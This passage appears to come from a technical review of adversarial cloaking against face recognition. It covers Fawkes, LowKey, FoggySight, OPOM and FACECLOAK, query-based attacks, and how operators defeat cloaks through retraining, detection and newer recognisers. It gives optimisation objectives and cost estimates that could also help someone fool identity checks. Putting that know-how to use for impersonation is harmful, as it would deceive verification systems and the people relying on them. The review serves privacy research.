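The methods described so far give every pixel the same budget, including those in the background. SSM-Attack (2026), an earlier method by Parlayıcı and colleagues, uses a neural network to predict a separate budget for each pixel, then searches for a perturbation within those budgets. The largest change to any pixel value is 26/255, compared with a uniform budget of 16/255 for the baseline MI-FGSM attack.

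In the leave-one-out test on 1,000 portraits, with realistic detection and alignment, SSM-Attack succeeded on 86.0% and MI-FGSM on 24.4%. (MI-FGSM did better in the smaller comparison above, which was a separate run.) Learning where to distribute the perturbation budget explains only a small part of the gap between the two attacks. On a subset of 300 portraits, SSM-Attack succeeded on 82.5% with the learned map and 72.5% with a uniform budget, while MI-FGSM succeeded on 20.5%.

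The map may not need to be learned. In another experiment, Parlayıcı and colleagues tested one attack with a uniform budget and with a fixed bell-shaped budget that had the same average but was highest at the centre of the face. The success rate rose from 38.4% with the uniform budget to 86.0% with the bell-shaped one, matching SSM-Attack's result on the larger set. The comparison isn't quite even, because the fixed map allowed changes of up to 32/255 at its peak. But it does show that a simple rule of concentrating changes on the face can achieve much of what the learned map does.

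### Querying the system instead

In principle, a user who can submit pictures to the recogniser needs no surrogate. If the system returns similarity scores, the user can change one pixel value, submit the picture again and see how the score changes. Doing this for all 37,632 values gives one gradient, so an attack with 50 steps would take about 1.9 million queries. In the linear example, each change would also move the score by only 0.00003, which is lost when the service rounds to two or three decimals.

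Practical methods change many values at once. If the program treats each 8-by-8 block of pixels as a unit, separately for each colour, there are 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 blocks, and 50 steps take 29,400 queries. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per query, this costs about $29 per photograph, compared with $1,900 for the pixel-by-pixel method. The coarser pattern is less precise, so the user may need a larger perturbation budget or more steps.

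A system that returns only "match" or "no match" gives the attack program less information, because most small changes to the picture don't change the answer. The program can start from a picture so heavily altered that the system rejects it, then move back towards the original until the system accepts it again. Halving the interval between the two pictures ten times locates the point where the answer changes to within a thousandth of the distance between them. From there the program tries small random changes and records which ones change the answer, getting at most one bit of information from each query.

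The PimEyes subscription described in the first section allows searches for up to 75 faces a day. At that rate, the 588 queries for one coarse gradient would take about eight days, and 50 steps would take more than a year. The pixel-by-pixel method would take about 500 days for one gradient. The attack would also need a usable score from the results page, and a ranked list of faces does not provide one.

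Chandrasekaran and colleagues rejected queries for Face-Off partly because commercial services charge for them and often limit their rate, and partly because the process may begin by sending the operator the user's original face. A user who wants to stay out of face databases would be sending thousands of near-copies of their portrait to a company that runs one. Users also cannot use queries to test a cloaked reference photograph before posting it, because the operator has not yet collected it.

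More efficient methods exist, but the ones that need the fewest queries may solve a different problem. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to create synthetic faces that look unlike a target person but that the recogniser identifies as that person. The method uses the fact that embeddings of people who share an attribute, such as gender, lie in a common region. It needs very few queries, and none of them depends on the answer to an earlier one. It could help a forger pass an identity check, but it doesn't help a user who wants to post a recognisable holiday picture, because the synthetic face looks like somebody else.

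For most private people, then, queries are at best a final check. A user could submit the finished picture once to a public search engine to see whether their own name or photographs come up, but this would test only one operator's system on one day.

### From several public models to an unknown one

Without queries, the user has to infer that a perturbation which fools several public models will also fool the operator's model. The leave-one-out test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the held-out model influences the design of the method even though it isn't used to calculate the perturbation. Researchers see how each version of their method scores on all four models and naturally publish one that scores well. The four models date from 2016 to 2019, according to Parlayıcı and colleagues, and many papers have used them.

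An average over several models can also hide large differences between them. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) compares masks computed on one ArcFace model and tested on six recognisers. A search counts as a success if the first result is not the user. OPOM, which computes one reusable mask for all of a person's photographs, averaged 74.2% in its best version, but its rate ranged from 58.7% to 82.9% depending on the recogniser. AdvCloak, which generates such a mask with a trained network, ranged only from 74.7% to 82.0%. Its average fell from 78.4% to 68.9% when the user had to be absent from the first five results, a criterion closer to what matters on a search engine's results page.

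Public models may also share an input size. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace all take pictures of 112 by 112 pixels, while FaceNet takes 160 by 160. Software that shrinks a photograph to 112 pixels across samples it at 112 regularly spaced positions, and a fine-grained perturbation can become tuned to those positions. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this by moving the positions by half a pixel of the shrunken picture and changing nothing else. MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 66.0% to 10.5% on IR152, from 57.5% to 5.5% on MobileFace and from 47.5% to 3.0% on IRSE50. On FaceNet, which does not share those positions with its three surrogates, it fell only from 47.5% to 36.5%.

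Some of the apparent transfer between architectures therefore came from shrinking images in the same way. Coarser perturbations depend less on this. When Parlayıcı and colleagues computed the MI-FGSM pattern at half the resolution and enlarged it, the success rate on FaceNet rose from 47.0% to 70.7%.

A more direct test is to give the same altered pictures to recognisers that no attack used as a surrogate. Parlayıcı and colleagues chose three recent ones, trained on the large face collections WebFace600K and Glint360K. MI-FGSM's success dropped from 24.4% in the leave-one-out test to 1.9% on the recent models, and SSM-Attack's from 86.0% to 35.1%. Both tests used the same realistic detection and alignment and the same nominal false-accept rate of 1%, so most of this loss must come from the change of recogniser.

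Transfer to an unseen model can still work well. A version of SSM-Attack that accounts for alignment when computing the perturbation succeeded with 83.9% of the pictures on the recent models, down from 98.2% in the leave-one-out test. But the leave-one-out scores did not predict how much each attack's success rate would drop. SSM-Attack's fell by about 51 points and the alignment-aware version's by about 14, although both had been high on the four older models.

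Commercial services are the closest researchers can get to the systems users worry about. Chandrasekaran and colleagues computed perturbations on two kinds of public network, FaceNet and CenterNet, and got altered pictures past services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. This shows that transfer to a proprietary model is possible, but Parlayıcı and colleagues later got much less favourable results for a plain attack. MI-FGSM, which had scored 72.0% in a laboratory test without alignment, scored 13.1% on Face++ and 8.0% on Amazon's Rekognition.

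The laboratory test with alignment had predicted 13.0% for Face++, so the missing alignment step may account for nearly all of the drop. Over several attacks, the test's predictions were off by an average of 7.2 percentage points for Face++ and 23.8 for Rekognition, though no single threshold on Rekognition's scores gave a 1% false-accept rate. A realistic laboratory test can thus be fairly accurate for one commercial system and far off for another, and a user without access to the operator's system cannot tell which case applies.

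## Control of the reference photographs: Fawkes, LowKey and their successors

Fawkes and LowKey, the best-known tools against face search, alter reference photographs rather than probes. They work only if the cloaks transfer to an unknown model and the operator holds cloaked photographs of the user and few or no uncloaked ones.

### How Fawkes gives the operator a wrong position

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe a program that a user can run on a laptop with any public feature extractor *f*. It works as follows:

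1. **Choose a target person.** The program draws random people from a public face collection and computes *C*ₖ, the average embedding of each person *k*. For each candidate it finds the distance to the closest of the user's own photographs, and it picks the candidate for whom this distance is largest:

   maximise over *k*: min over *x* of ‖*f*(*x*) − *C*ₖ‖

2. **Compute a cloak for each photograph.** The program pairs the user's photograph *x* with a random photograph *x*_T of the target. It then looks for the perturbation *δ* that brings the two embeddings together:

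   minimise ‖*f*(*x*_T) − *f*(*x* + *δ*)‖ + *λ* · max(|*δ*| − *ρ*, 0)

Here |*δ*| is the visible change as measured by DSSIM, which tracks how much a picture's structure has changed, and *ρ* is the budget. The second term is zero while the change stays within the budget and grows as the change exceeds it. *λ* sets how heavily the program penalises the excess.

3. **Post the results.** The user puts only cloaked photographs online and removes their name from clean ones.

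4. **Let the operator learn.** The operator scrapes the cloaked photographs and files them under the user's name, close to the target's position. A later snapshot lands at the user's true position, where no photograph carries their name, so the recogniser picks whoever is nearest.

Shan and colleagues had the program move each embedding towards a target, rather than as far as possible from the original, because a target makes the search faster and an extreme embedding would be easy for the operator to spot. The target doesn't have to be in the operator's collection, but the collection must contain somebody else whose embeddings lie closer to the user's true position than the cloaked ones do. In their tests, protection was 68% when the recogniser covered only two people and above 99% when it covered more than six.

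In their main experiments, Shan and colleagues cloaked all the training photographs of one public figure and left everyone else's unchanged. They added a final layer to an already trained extractor and trained it to classify photographs by name. When the user and operator used the same extractor and the DSSIM budget was 0.007, the recogniser misidentified every clean test photograph of that person.

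The cloaks moved the embeddings much less when the operator used a different extractor. Shan and colleagues largely solved this by computing cloaks on an extractor they had trained to resist small perturbations. A cloak that shifts such an extractor's embeddings has to change features that other networks also use. These "robust" cloaks protected the user in 95% to 100% of tests, and in 100% when the operator trained a whole recogniser from scratch.

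The Fawkes paper also reports tests on three commercial services with 82 photographs of one co-author, 50 used as references and 32 as clean probes. Ordinary cloaks gave a protection rate of 100% on Microsoft Azure Face, 34% on Amazon Rekognition and 0% on Face++. Robust cloaks gave 100% on all three. But a test on one face with 50 reference photographs is weak evidence about searches through millions of people.

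Protection also depends on the kind of recogniser. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested later cloaks, protection was at least 93% against a recogniser with a trained final layer, the kind used in the main Fawkes experiments. It was between 73% and 77% against a search for the nearest reference, which is closer to how a large search engine works.

### From version 0.3 to version 1.0

The Fawkes program came out in July 2020 as version 0.3. Its surrogate was WebFace, an extractor named after the photographs used to train it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried several extractors and found that this version's cloaks substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace.

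Fawkes 1.0, released in April 2021, used a newer surrogate model, Celeb1M, trained with the ArcFace method. The new cloaks gave 100% protection against Celeb1M and transferred to three other established feature extractors.

By then the program had reached 500,000 downloads, and many users had presumably posted pictures with the weaker cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues simulated such a user by cloaking half of a person's photographs with the old version and half with the new one. Protection against Celeb1M fell from 100% to 6%. A photograph with a failed cloak was about as useful to that recogniser as a clean one, so updating the program did little to protect users whose old pictures the operator already had.

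### LowKey: several surrogates and the whole front end

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that Fawkes treats recognition as sorting photographs into known names, while large systems compare embeddings from a finished extractor. Their own tool has no target person and pushes each reference photograph's embedding away from its original position. In slightly simplified form, the program looks for the altered picture *x*′ that maximises

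(1/2*n*) Σᵢ [ ‖*f*ᵢ(*A*(*x*)) − *f*ᵢ(*A*(*x*′))‖² + ‖*f*ᵢ(*A*(*x*)) − *f*ᵢ(*A*(*G*(*x*′)))‖² ] − *α* · LPIPS(*x*, *x*′)

The sum runs over *n* = 4 surrogates, which combine two network architectures with two training methods, ArcFace and CosFace. *A* stands for the front end, which aligns and resizes the photograph. The program can trace the gradient back through these steps to the full photograph, so it designs the cloak for the aligned and resized image that the network receives.

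*G* is a blur. The objective includes both the sharp and blurred copies, so optimising it tends to produce soft changes that survive smoothing. In one test, the operator blurred the photographs before computing embeddings. The recognisers still identified 13% to 23% of probes when the cloaks were made without the blur term, but at most 1% when they were made with the full method.

The last term limits the visible change to the picture. LPIPS measures the difference between two pictures using the features of a network trained on ordinary objects, and *α*, set at 0.05, determines the weight given to that difference. LowKey sets no fixed limit on the change, so some photographs change more than others. The program takes 50 steps, which averaged 32 seconds per photograph on a 2018-generation graphics card, compared with 54 seconds for Fawkes.

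Cloaks made with four surrogates protected users much better than cloaks made with one. Cherepanova and colleagues tested them against a ResNet-50 recogniser that was not among the four, and counted a search as successful if the user appeared among the 50 closest matches. When the cloaks came from a single surrogate with a different architecture and training method, 46.2% of searches succeeded, compared with 4.2% for cloaks from all four. However, all the networks were trained on the same collection of faces, which probably made transfer easier.

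The tests on commercial services were much larger than those for Fawkes. Cherepanova and colleagues used FaceScrub, which contains photographs of 530 celebrities, and cloaked every reference photograph of 100 of them. For the Amazon test, they added a million photographs of other people. The table shows how often a search with a clean probe found the right person, so lower figures mean better protection.

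| Search | No cloak on the references | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 closest matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Shan and colleagues had reported 100% protection on both services. No single cause of the difference stands out, because the tests compared one face against 100, a few dozen photographs against a million, and possibly different settings of the program. Cherepanova and colleagues used Fawkes at its strongest setting, but before version 1.0 came out. Their result agrees with what Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later found about version 0.3, and it comes from a more realistic search. The row for the 50 closest matches is especially damaging to Fawkes, because an investigator who read down the list would have found nearly everyone.

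LowKey worked less well on full-size photographs. In a test with ten people, Amazon's service had the right person among its 50 closest matches in 32.5% of searches, even with LowKey at its highest strength. Microsoft's closest match was never the right person. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the weaker protection to the services' own detection, alignment and resizing, which affect large pictures more, and advise users to cloak smaller pictures.

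Both sets of results describe the recognisers of 2020 and early 2021. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues soon showed that newer or specially retrained models defeat both tools. Even against the recognisers of the time, the tools worked only if nearly all of the operator's photographs of the user were cloaked.

### Nine cloaked photographs and one clean one

As the street snapshot example showed, one clean reference can undo the protection of nine cloaked ones. Suppose a new picture of the woman has a similarity of 0.15 to each cloaked reference, 0.55 to the clean one and 0.31 to the closest stranger (these numbers are invented).

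Posting another 90 cloaked photographs wouldn't help her. The clean share would fall from 10% to 1%, but the clean photograph would still score 0.55 and rank first. In a nearest-neighbour search, protection depends on how many clean photographs exist and how closely they resemble the probe, and hardly at all on their share of the total.

The share does matter if the operator averages all the embeddings under one name. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all the cloaked photographs have the same embedding, that all the clean ones have the same embedding, and that the similarity between the two is also 0.15. If *m* of the ten photographs are clean, the new picture's similarity to the average is

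(0.15(10 − *m*) + 0.55*m*) / √((10 − *m*)² + *m*² + 0.3*m*(10 − *m*))

| Clean photographs out of ten | Similarity to the nearest reference | Similarity to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

With averaging, she would rank below the stranger at 0.31 until the third clean photograph was added. But the operator chooses the method, and a service like PimEyes, which links each face to the page it came from, has good reason to compare photographs one by one.

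Shan and colleagues measured the effect of uncloaked photographs on a recogniser with a trained final layer. Cloaked photographs have some influence on this kind of recogniser because the final layer learns boundaries between named people. Even so, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photographs were uncloaked, which for a user with ten photographs means two.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues repeated the experiment with a nearest-neighbour search. They found that one clean photograph sharply reduced protection even when the user had cloaked all the others, and concluded that a single such upload "already breaks current attacks". The experiment favoured the user by counting only the closest match rather than a list of candidates.

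In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) examined the lists of closest matches that a face search returns, using a reference set with 50 photographs of each of 19 people. When a user cloaked all 50, a search with an uncloaked photograph of that user returned at least one of them among the 100 closest matches only about 10% of the time. When the user cloaked only 75% of the photographs, that rate rose sharply.

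Adding photographs to the reference set gives the operator more chances of a match even if all of them are cloaked, because each imperfect cloak may still produce one. The ten people in LowKey's test of full-size photographs had an average of 17 references each. When Cherepanova and colleagues cut this to five, the rate at which Amazon's system returned a correct match among its 50 closest fell from 32.5% to 11%. They suggest that users change their profile picture less often, whereas Shan and colleagues advise users to remedy leaks of clean photographs by flooding the operator with cloaked ones.

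### Photographs that the user cannot cloak

Most people who install a cloaking tool already have pictures online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think this would defeat cloaking even if a cloak could fool every future recogniser. An operator can limit the reference set to pictures posted before 2020, when the first cloaking tools appeared, and compare new photographs with those. This works for years because faces change slowly. The researchers note that a recogniser that has learned a face at age 20 can reliably identify it at 30.

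Deleting an old picture from a website does not delete the operator's copy. Evtimov and colleagues therefore distinguish people whose photographs an operator has already scraped from people who never posted any or kept them private. Only the second group can start with a fully cloaked reference set, and it stays fully cloaked only if every photograph the operator later collects is cloaked too.

Other people make that difficult. Shan and colleagues list friends, family, news media, employers and government websites as sources of clean photographs, and each calls for a different response:

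- **Friends and family.** A user can remove name tags from group pictures, and an unlabelled face is less useful to an operator. But Shan and colleagues point out that an operator may be able to restore the names by comparing friend lists: if everyone else in the picture has one friend in common, the remaining face is probably that friend's.
- **Employers and news media.** A staff page or a press report often puts a clear portrait right next to a full name, which is the best kind of reference photograph. The user can ask for its removal, and in some countries has a legal right to it, but can rarely insist on a cloaked version.
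- **The state.** Authorities that take passport or licence photographs themselves hold clean pictures with verified names. Shan and colleagues expect Fawkes to matter less against agencies with legal access to such pictures than against companies that scrape the web.

They also assume that the operator is not the social network. A platform could solve part of the problem by altering every photograph automatically on upload, as Evtimov and colleagues suggest. This would also cover pictures posted by friends, but it would not protect anyone on other websites, and the company would have to agree.

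### Decoys from a second account or from other people

Users who cannot remove their clean photographs can try to add misleading ones. Shan and colleagues propose that the user open a second account under another name, a Sybil account, and fill it with pictures of somebody else or of an invented face. The program cloaks these pictures so that their embeddings fall at the user's true position. That region then contains two names, and the recogniser may choose the wrong one.

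With one Sybil picture for each of the user's cloaked photographs, protection stayed above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's photographs were clean. The paper's headline claim of more than 80% protection with half the photographs clean also depends on a Sybil account. In these tests, the user knew which extractor the operator used. When Shan and colleagues designed the Sybil pictures to work on four possible extractors at once, protection averaged above 65% for the same share of clean photographs.

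FoggySight turns this into a community scheme. Volunteers, called protectors, alter photographs of themselves so that the embeddings land near those of a person who wants protection. They post these decoys under their own names. If a decoy shows protector *x* and the aim is position *v*, the program computes

minimise ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *v*‖², with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*

where *f* now gives embeddings scaled to length 1. A search for the protected person should then return a crowd of protectors ahead of any clean photograph.

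The choice of *v* matters because nobody knows the exact embedding of the next probe in advance. When all protectors aimed at the same photograph of the protected person, the closest match still showed that person in 80% to 90% of searches. When each protector aimed at a randomly chosen photograph of the person, the share fell to about 20%, although every list of 100 matches still contained at least one clean photograph. Aiming at the average of the person's embeddings worked less well for the closest match but took fewer decoys to push clean photographs out of a long list.

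Protectors who had the operator's model needed two to four decoys for each clean photograph. Evtimov and colleagues did not have the model behind Microsoft's service, and they needed 36 decoys per clean photograph to bring identification below 10%. They also had to raise the perturbation budget from 0.04 to 0.5, where 1 is the standard deviation of the picture's pixel values.

If everyone who receives protection also provides it, each participant has to post, on average, as many decoys as they need themselves. At these ratios, someone with 20 clean photographs online would have to post 720 heavily altered pictures to counter one service.

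Protectors also take a risk, because the search may return their names instead of the name of the person in the picture. Evtimov and colleagues therefore want many protectors to share the work, so that the results list many names without identifying anyone in particular. They call the benefit plausible deniability and say the scheme is "absolutely not sufficient" for people who must not be found.

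Instead of assuming that most of the user's own photographs are cloaked, FoggySight assumes that many other people will keep posting decoys and that the operator will keep collecting them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that an operator who uses only photographs from before 2020 would have no decoys.

### One mask for all of a person's photographs

Fawkes and LowKey compute a new cloak for every photograph. *OPOM* ("one person one mask"; Zhong and Deng, 2022) computes a single perturbation that a user can add to any picture of themselves, including the frames of a video. Unlike Fawkes and LowKey, it alters the probe and assumes that the operator's references are clean. OPOM is therefore an evasion method, and it does not protect the user against a snapshot that somebody else takes.

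A mask computed on one photograph tends to fail on others with a different pose or light. To avoid this, the program takes up to ten photographs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and considers the whole region *H* that their embeddings span, meaning every weighted average with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It then looks for the mask *m* that moves all the photographs out of that region:

maximise Σᵢ distance(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *m*), *H*), with no pixel value changing by more than *ε*

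Zhong and Deng tested the masks on 500 people with a budget of 8 out of 255. For each search they put one clean photograph of the user among 10,000 pictures of strangers, and counted the user as protected if the closest match was a stranger. Masks computed on an ArcFace surrogate protected users in an average of 76.5% of searches, ranging from 63.2% to 86.5% depending on the recogniser. Using the plain average of the embeddings instead of the region *H* gave 75.7%, so the region added little protection. Masks often failed on photographs that differed strongly from the ten originals, such as those with the face turned far to the side or partly covered.

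(The average of 74.2% that *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* gives for OPOM with an ArcFace surrogate comes from figures that Zhong and Deng's own table lists under a different surrogate.)

The main advantage of a precomputed mask is speed, since adding it to a photograph takes practically no time. In Zhong and Deng's comparison, methods that compute a perturbation for each photograph protected users better, but took 1.65 to 3.5 seconds per photograph on a graphics processor and up to 41 seconds without one.

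However, a reusable mask protects much less once the operator has collected masked photographs as references. The mask shifts the old reference and the new probe in much the same way, so the two match. Zhong and Deng tested this by putting masked photographs in the reference set. In one case, protection fell from 78.0% to 20.1%, and across all combinations of surrogate and recogniser it fell to between 9.3% and 24.5%.

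They also gave each person several masks that differed as much as possible. With five masks, protection in the same case was 82.8% when the reference carried a different mask from the probe, but only 65.8% when the reference was clean. With ten masks, protection against a clean reference fell to 54.7%. Rotating the masks only delays the problem, because once the operator has a photograph with each of the five masks, every new picture shares its mask with one of them.

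FACECLOAK, the method in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, reduces the number of photographs the user must supply from ten to one. The Arc2Face generator uses the embedding of that photograph to produce eight synthetic portraits of the same person with different expressions, poses and lighting. FACECLOAK then computes a mask on these portraits that moves their embeddings towards the most dissimilar face in a collection and away from the most similar one. A user who needs a remote server for the calculation therefore sends it only one picture.

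On recognisers that the program had not used, masks made from eight synthetic portraits protected as well as masks made from eight real photographs. Average protection rose from 68.8% with two synthetic portraits to 75.0% with eight, but only to 75.8% with 64.

With all its refinements, FACECLOAK kept the user from being the top match in 85.4% to 88.3% of searches on Zhong and Deng's set of 500 people, depending on the surrogate model. The comparison with OPOM is not like for like, because FACECLOAK nominally has the same budget of 8 out of 255 but allows changes of up to 32 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in finely detailed areas. Of its refinements, the larger changes around facial features helped most.

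Like OPOM, FACECLOAK reduces the computation needed for cloaking but gives the user no control over the reference photographs. It also applies the same mask to each of the user's probe photographs, so an operator who enrols masked photographs could probably exploit it in the same way.

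## Lasting protection: fixed photographs against changing models

A cloak can stop working when the operator changes recognisers, even if the photograph stays the same. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues based a general argument against cloaking reference photographs on this possibility, and tested the argument on Fawkes and LowKey.

### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The operator keeps a copy of each scraped photograph, and the user cannot alter that copy.
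2. The operator chooses a recogniser after the user has chosen a cloak.
3. Faces change so slowly that a photograph remains a usable reference for many years.
4. During those years the operator will obtain a recogniser that the cloak does not fool.
5. Therefore the cloak will fail while the photograph can still identify the user.

The premises about copies, order and ageing are hard to dispute, but the prediction about future recognisers needs evidence. It could come true because the field advances or because the operator deliberately trains a recogniser on cloaked pictures.

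A user stays protected over a period only if every cloaked reference scores below the match threshold on every recogniser the operator uses in that period. If even one reference reaches the threshold on one recogniser, the operator can identify the user and keep using that recogniser, however much cloaking tools improve.

### One round or many

The standard analysis treats poisoning as a game with one round. The user alters photographs *X*, labelled with names *Y*, to produce *X*′. The operator receives *X*′ and *Y* and builds a recogniser. Then somebody submits a new, unaltered photograph. The user wins if the recogniser misidentifies the new photograph and an idealised referee judges the altered photographs to be close to the originals.

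Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that this game stops too early, and propose one with many rounds. In each round, the user posts new photographs with the best cloak available, and the operator may also change methods. Because the operator keeps everything from earlier rounds, it can use a better recogniser on the whole collection, but the user can apply a better cloak only to new photographs.

Suppose a user posts ten photographs with a cloak from 2020 and ten with a better one from 2024. In 2025 the operator finds a recogniser that defeats only the older cloak. The operator can build the reference set from the ten old pictures and ignore the rest. If the system searches for the nearest reference, the operator can even keep the new pictures, because a clean snapshot will match the old ones wherever the new ones lie in feature space. Updating Fawkes therefore did little for people whose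 older cloaked pictures were already online.

For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that cloaking cannot lead to an arms race, in which each side responds to the other's latest improvement. A user's later improvements cannot protect photographs that the operator already holds.

### Why evasion reverses the order

A user who evades recognition can adapt after the operator changes the model. If the operator installs a new recogniser, somebody who wears patterned glasses past the camera can print new ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore leave evasion out of their argument and consider it favourable to the person who alters the image.

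This exemption does not cover every evasion tool. OPOM and FACECLOAK count as evasion because they alter the probe, but a picture posted on an anonymous account stays available, and anyone can save it and search with it again next year using a newer recogniser. As with Fawkes, the user cannot change the perturbation in copies that others have saved. Evasion lets the user adapt to the operator's current model only when the operator examines the image once and does not keep it.

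### Retraining on cloaked photographs

Instead of waiting for better models, an operator can run any photographs through the cloaking tools and study the results, because Fawkes is free software and LowKey has a website.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs also used to test LowKey. They used 70% of each person's photographs as references and the rest as clean probes. One celebrity stood in for the user, and a tool at its strongest setting altered all of that person's references. The search returned the name on the nearest reference. The researchers repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates. With the WebFace extractor, the search misidentified cloaked users in 55% to 77% of attempts, depending on the tool, and other people in 8%.

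They then retrained the extractor in four steps:

1. They took the clean photographs of 265 people, half of the collection.
2. They ran the photographs through the tools, using Fawkes 0.3 for all 265 people, LowKey for 150 and Fawkes 1.0 for 50.
3. They added a temporary final layer with one output for each person, and trained the whole network to name the person in clean and cloaked pictures alike.
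4. They removed the final layer and kept the network as an extractor.

The network is trained to match a person's clean and cloaked pictures to the same name, so it comes to rely on features that the tools don't change. The training took 500 steps of 32 pictures each, or 16,000 pictures counting repeats, far fewer than the millions of faces needed to train a new extractor.

The retrained extractor defeated all three tools, even for people outside the group of 265. Its error rate was no higher for cloaked users than for anyone else. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the study, puts the rate at 5% to 8%. The extractor also worked on cloaked photographs from PubFig, a separate collection of 150 celebrities that was not used in the training.

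Making a recogniser robust to the cloaks already in an operator's collection is much easier than usual, because those cloaks are fixed. Normally, whoever makes the perturbations can compute a new one against the improved network. An operator might even retrain a network to resist cloaks by accident, since many people have both cloaked and clean photographs online, and training on this mixture pushes the network towards treating them alike.

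### Detecting cloaked photographs

The operator can also train a detector to find cloaked pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues started from MobileNetV2, a small network for recognising everyday objects, trained it on clean and cloaked pictures of 25 people, and tested it on pictures of 20 others. For both LowKey and the strongest Fawkes setting, 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked (precision), and it flagged 99.8% of the cloaked pictures (recall). At the weakest Fawkes setting, it still flagged 98.4% of the cloaked pictures.

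An operator could use the detector to discard cloaked references and keep any clean ones, since a single clean photograph can identify the user. Wrongly discarding a few clean photographs would do the operator little harm. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that the police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

The test set held equal numbers of clean and cloaked pictures, but cloaked pictures are much rarer online. If one picture in a thousand were cloaked, a detector with the same error rates, run on a million pictures, would correctly flag 998 and wrongly flag about 2,000, so about two thirds of the flagged pictures would belong to people who had not cloaked them.

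Detection also worked less well on a tool missing from the training data. A detector trained on Fawkes pictures recognised LowKey with 99.4% accuracy, but one trained on LowKey found only 43.9% of the strongest Fawkes cloaks. A tool that the operator has never seen may therefore escape detection for a while, though a public tool is unlikely to stay unseen for long.

### Waiting for better recognisers

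Retraining and detection require an operator who knows about the tools, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that an operator who doesn't can still defeat the tools by upgrading the recogniser from time to time.

They first tested this idea on object recognition, where many models of known date are available. They computed perturbations, with a budget of 16 out of 255, on four networks that somebody could have used in 2015. The perturbations cut the accuracy of the four together from 93% to 0%, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the five best guesses. The researchers then showed the same pictures to later networks, including these:

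| Network | Published | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 93% | 36% |
| ResNeXt-101 | November 2016 | 95% | 44% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 98% | 79% |
| SK-ResNeXt-50 | March 2019 | 94% | 61% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 96% | 70% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 97% | 86% |

The perturbations clearly became less effective over five years, though not steadily, since they affected the 2018 network less than several later ones. They still had some effect, reducing ViT-16's accuracy from 83% to 57% on the stricter measure, which counts only the best guess.

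The researchers tested the face cloaks against extractors of different ages. Fawkes 0.3 had only ever worked on its own surrogate. Fawkes 1.0 worked on the older extractors but failed on MagFace, a recogniser published in March 2021, and on a version of CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching pictures with captions, that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey worked on MagFace and failed only on the adapted CLIP.

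The dates weaken this as evidence about the future. Fawkes 1.0 came out only a month after MagFace, and LowKey appeared in the same month as CLIP. Both failures show that a cloak may fail from the first day against a recogniser its designers did not use. Neither shows a cloak that worked against every recogniser of its time and later stopped working, though the object-recognition experiment comes closer to that.

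The adapted CLIP also took some care to build. Unmodified, it recognised 83% of clean FaceScrub probes, and LowKey raised its error rate to 29%. Training it on faces lifted its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The researchers therefore mixed the two sets of weights:

*θ* = 0.6 *θ*_trained + 0.4 *θ*_original

LowKey doubled the mixture's error rate, from 8% on clean probes to 16%, but this gives the user little protection. More accurate models are not always more resistant to old cloaks. An operator who knew nothing about cloaks and wanted only accuracy would have chosen the version trained on faces without mixing, which was much more vulnerable.

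Radiya-Dixit and colleagues propose that operators who don't want to give up accuracy run two recognisers. The system searches with the more accurate one first and switches to the more robust one if the nearest reference is not very similar to the probe. This works because a clean snapshot of a cloaked user usually has no close match. The researchers set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of clean pictures needed both recognisers, and the combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone. Where a person reviews the results, the system can instead show one candidate from each recogniser.

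Users could try to defeat the two-recogniser system by working together. If user A cloaks photographs so that their embeddings resemble user B's true embedding, a snapshot of B will match A closely, so the system will not consult the robust recogniser. The operator can respond by checking whether the matching reference carries a cloak. Users would then have to fool that detector too, with cloaks made before the operator built it.

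### What the experiments leave out

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues list several limitations. Their collections were tidy and only one person at a time used a cloak, which may have made the operator's task easier. Other choices favoured the cloaks. They counted only the closest match, although the police might be content with a list of 50 candidates. They also used pictures that were aligned and cropped in advance, so the cloaks did not have to survive an unknown system's own alignment and cropping.

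A perturbation made with old recognisers can still work against a new one. On the three recent recognisers that Parlayıcı and colleagues tried, plain MI-FGSM almost never worked, but the alignment-aware version of SSM-Attack still worked on most portraits. But those recognisers had not been trained to resist the perturbations, and the tests compared each altered portrait with its own original, not with a snapshot taken years later.

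A cloak can also fail against old recognisers. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recognisers would match an altered photograph to its original. At its strongest setting, Fawkes left 86.4% of the pairs matching on ArcFace and 51.9% on FaceNet. LowKey left 97.4% and 47.0%. This test is harsh, because an altered photograph resembles its own original more closely than any other photograph of the person. The low protection on ArcFace therefore reflects the harshness of the test more than progress in recognition.

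### Cleaning the photograph

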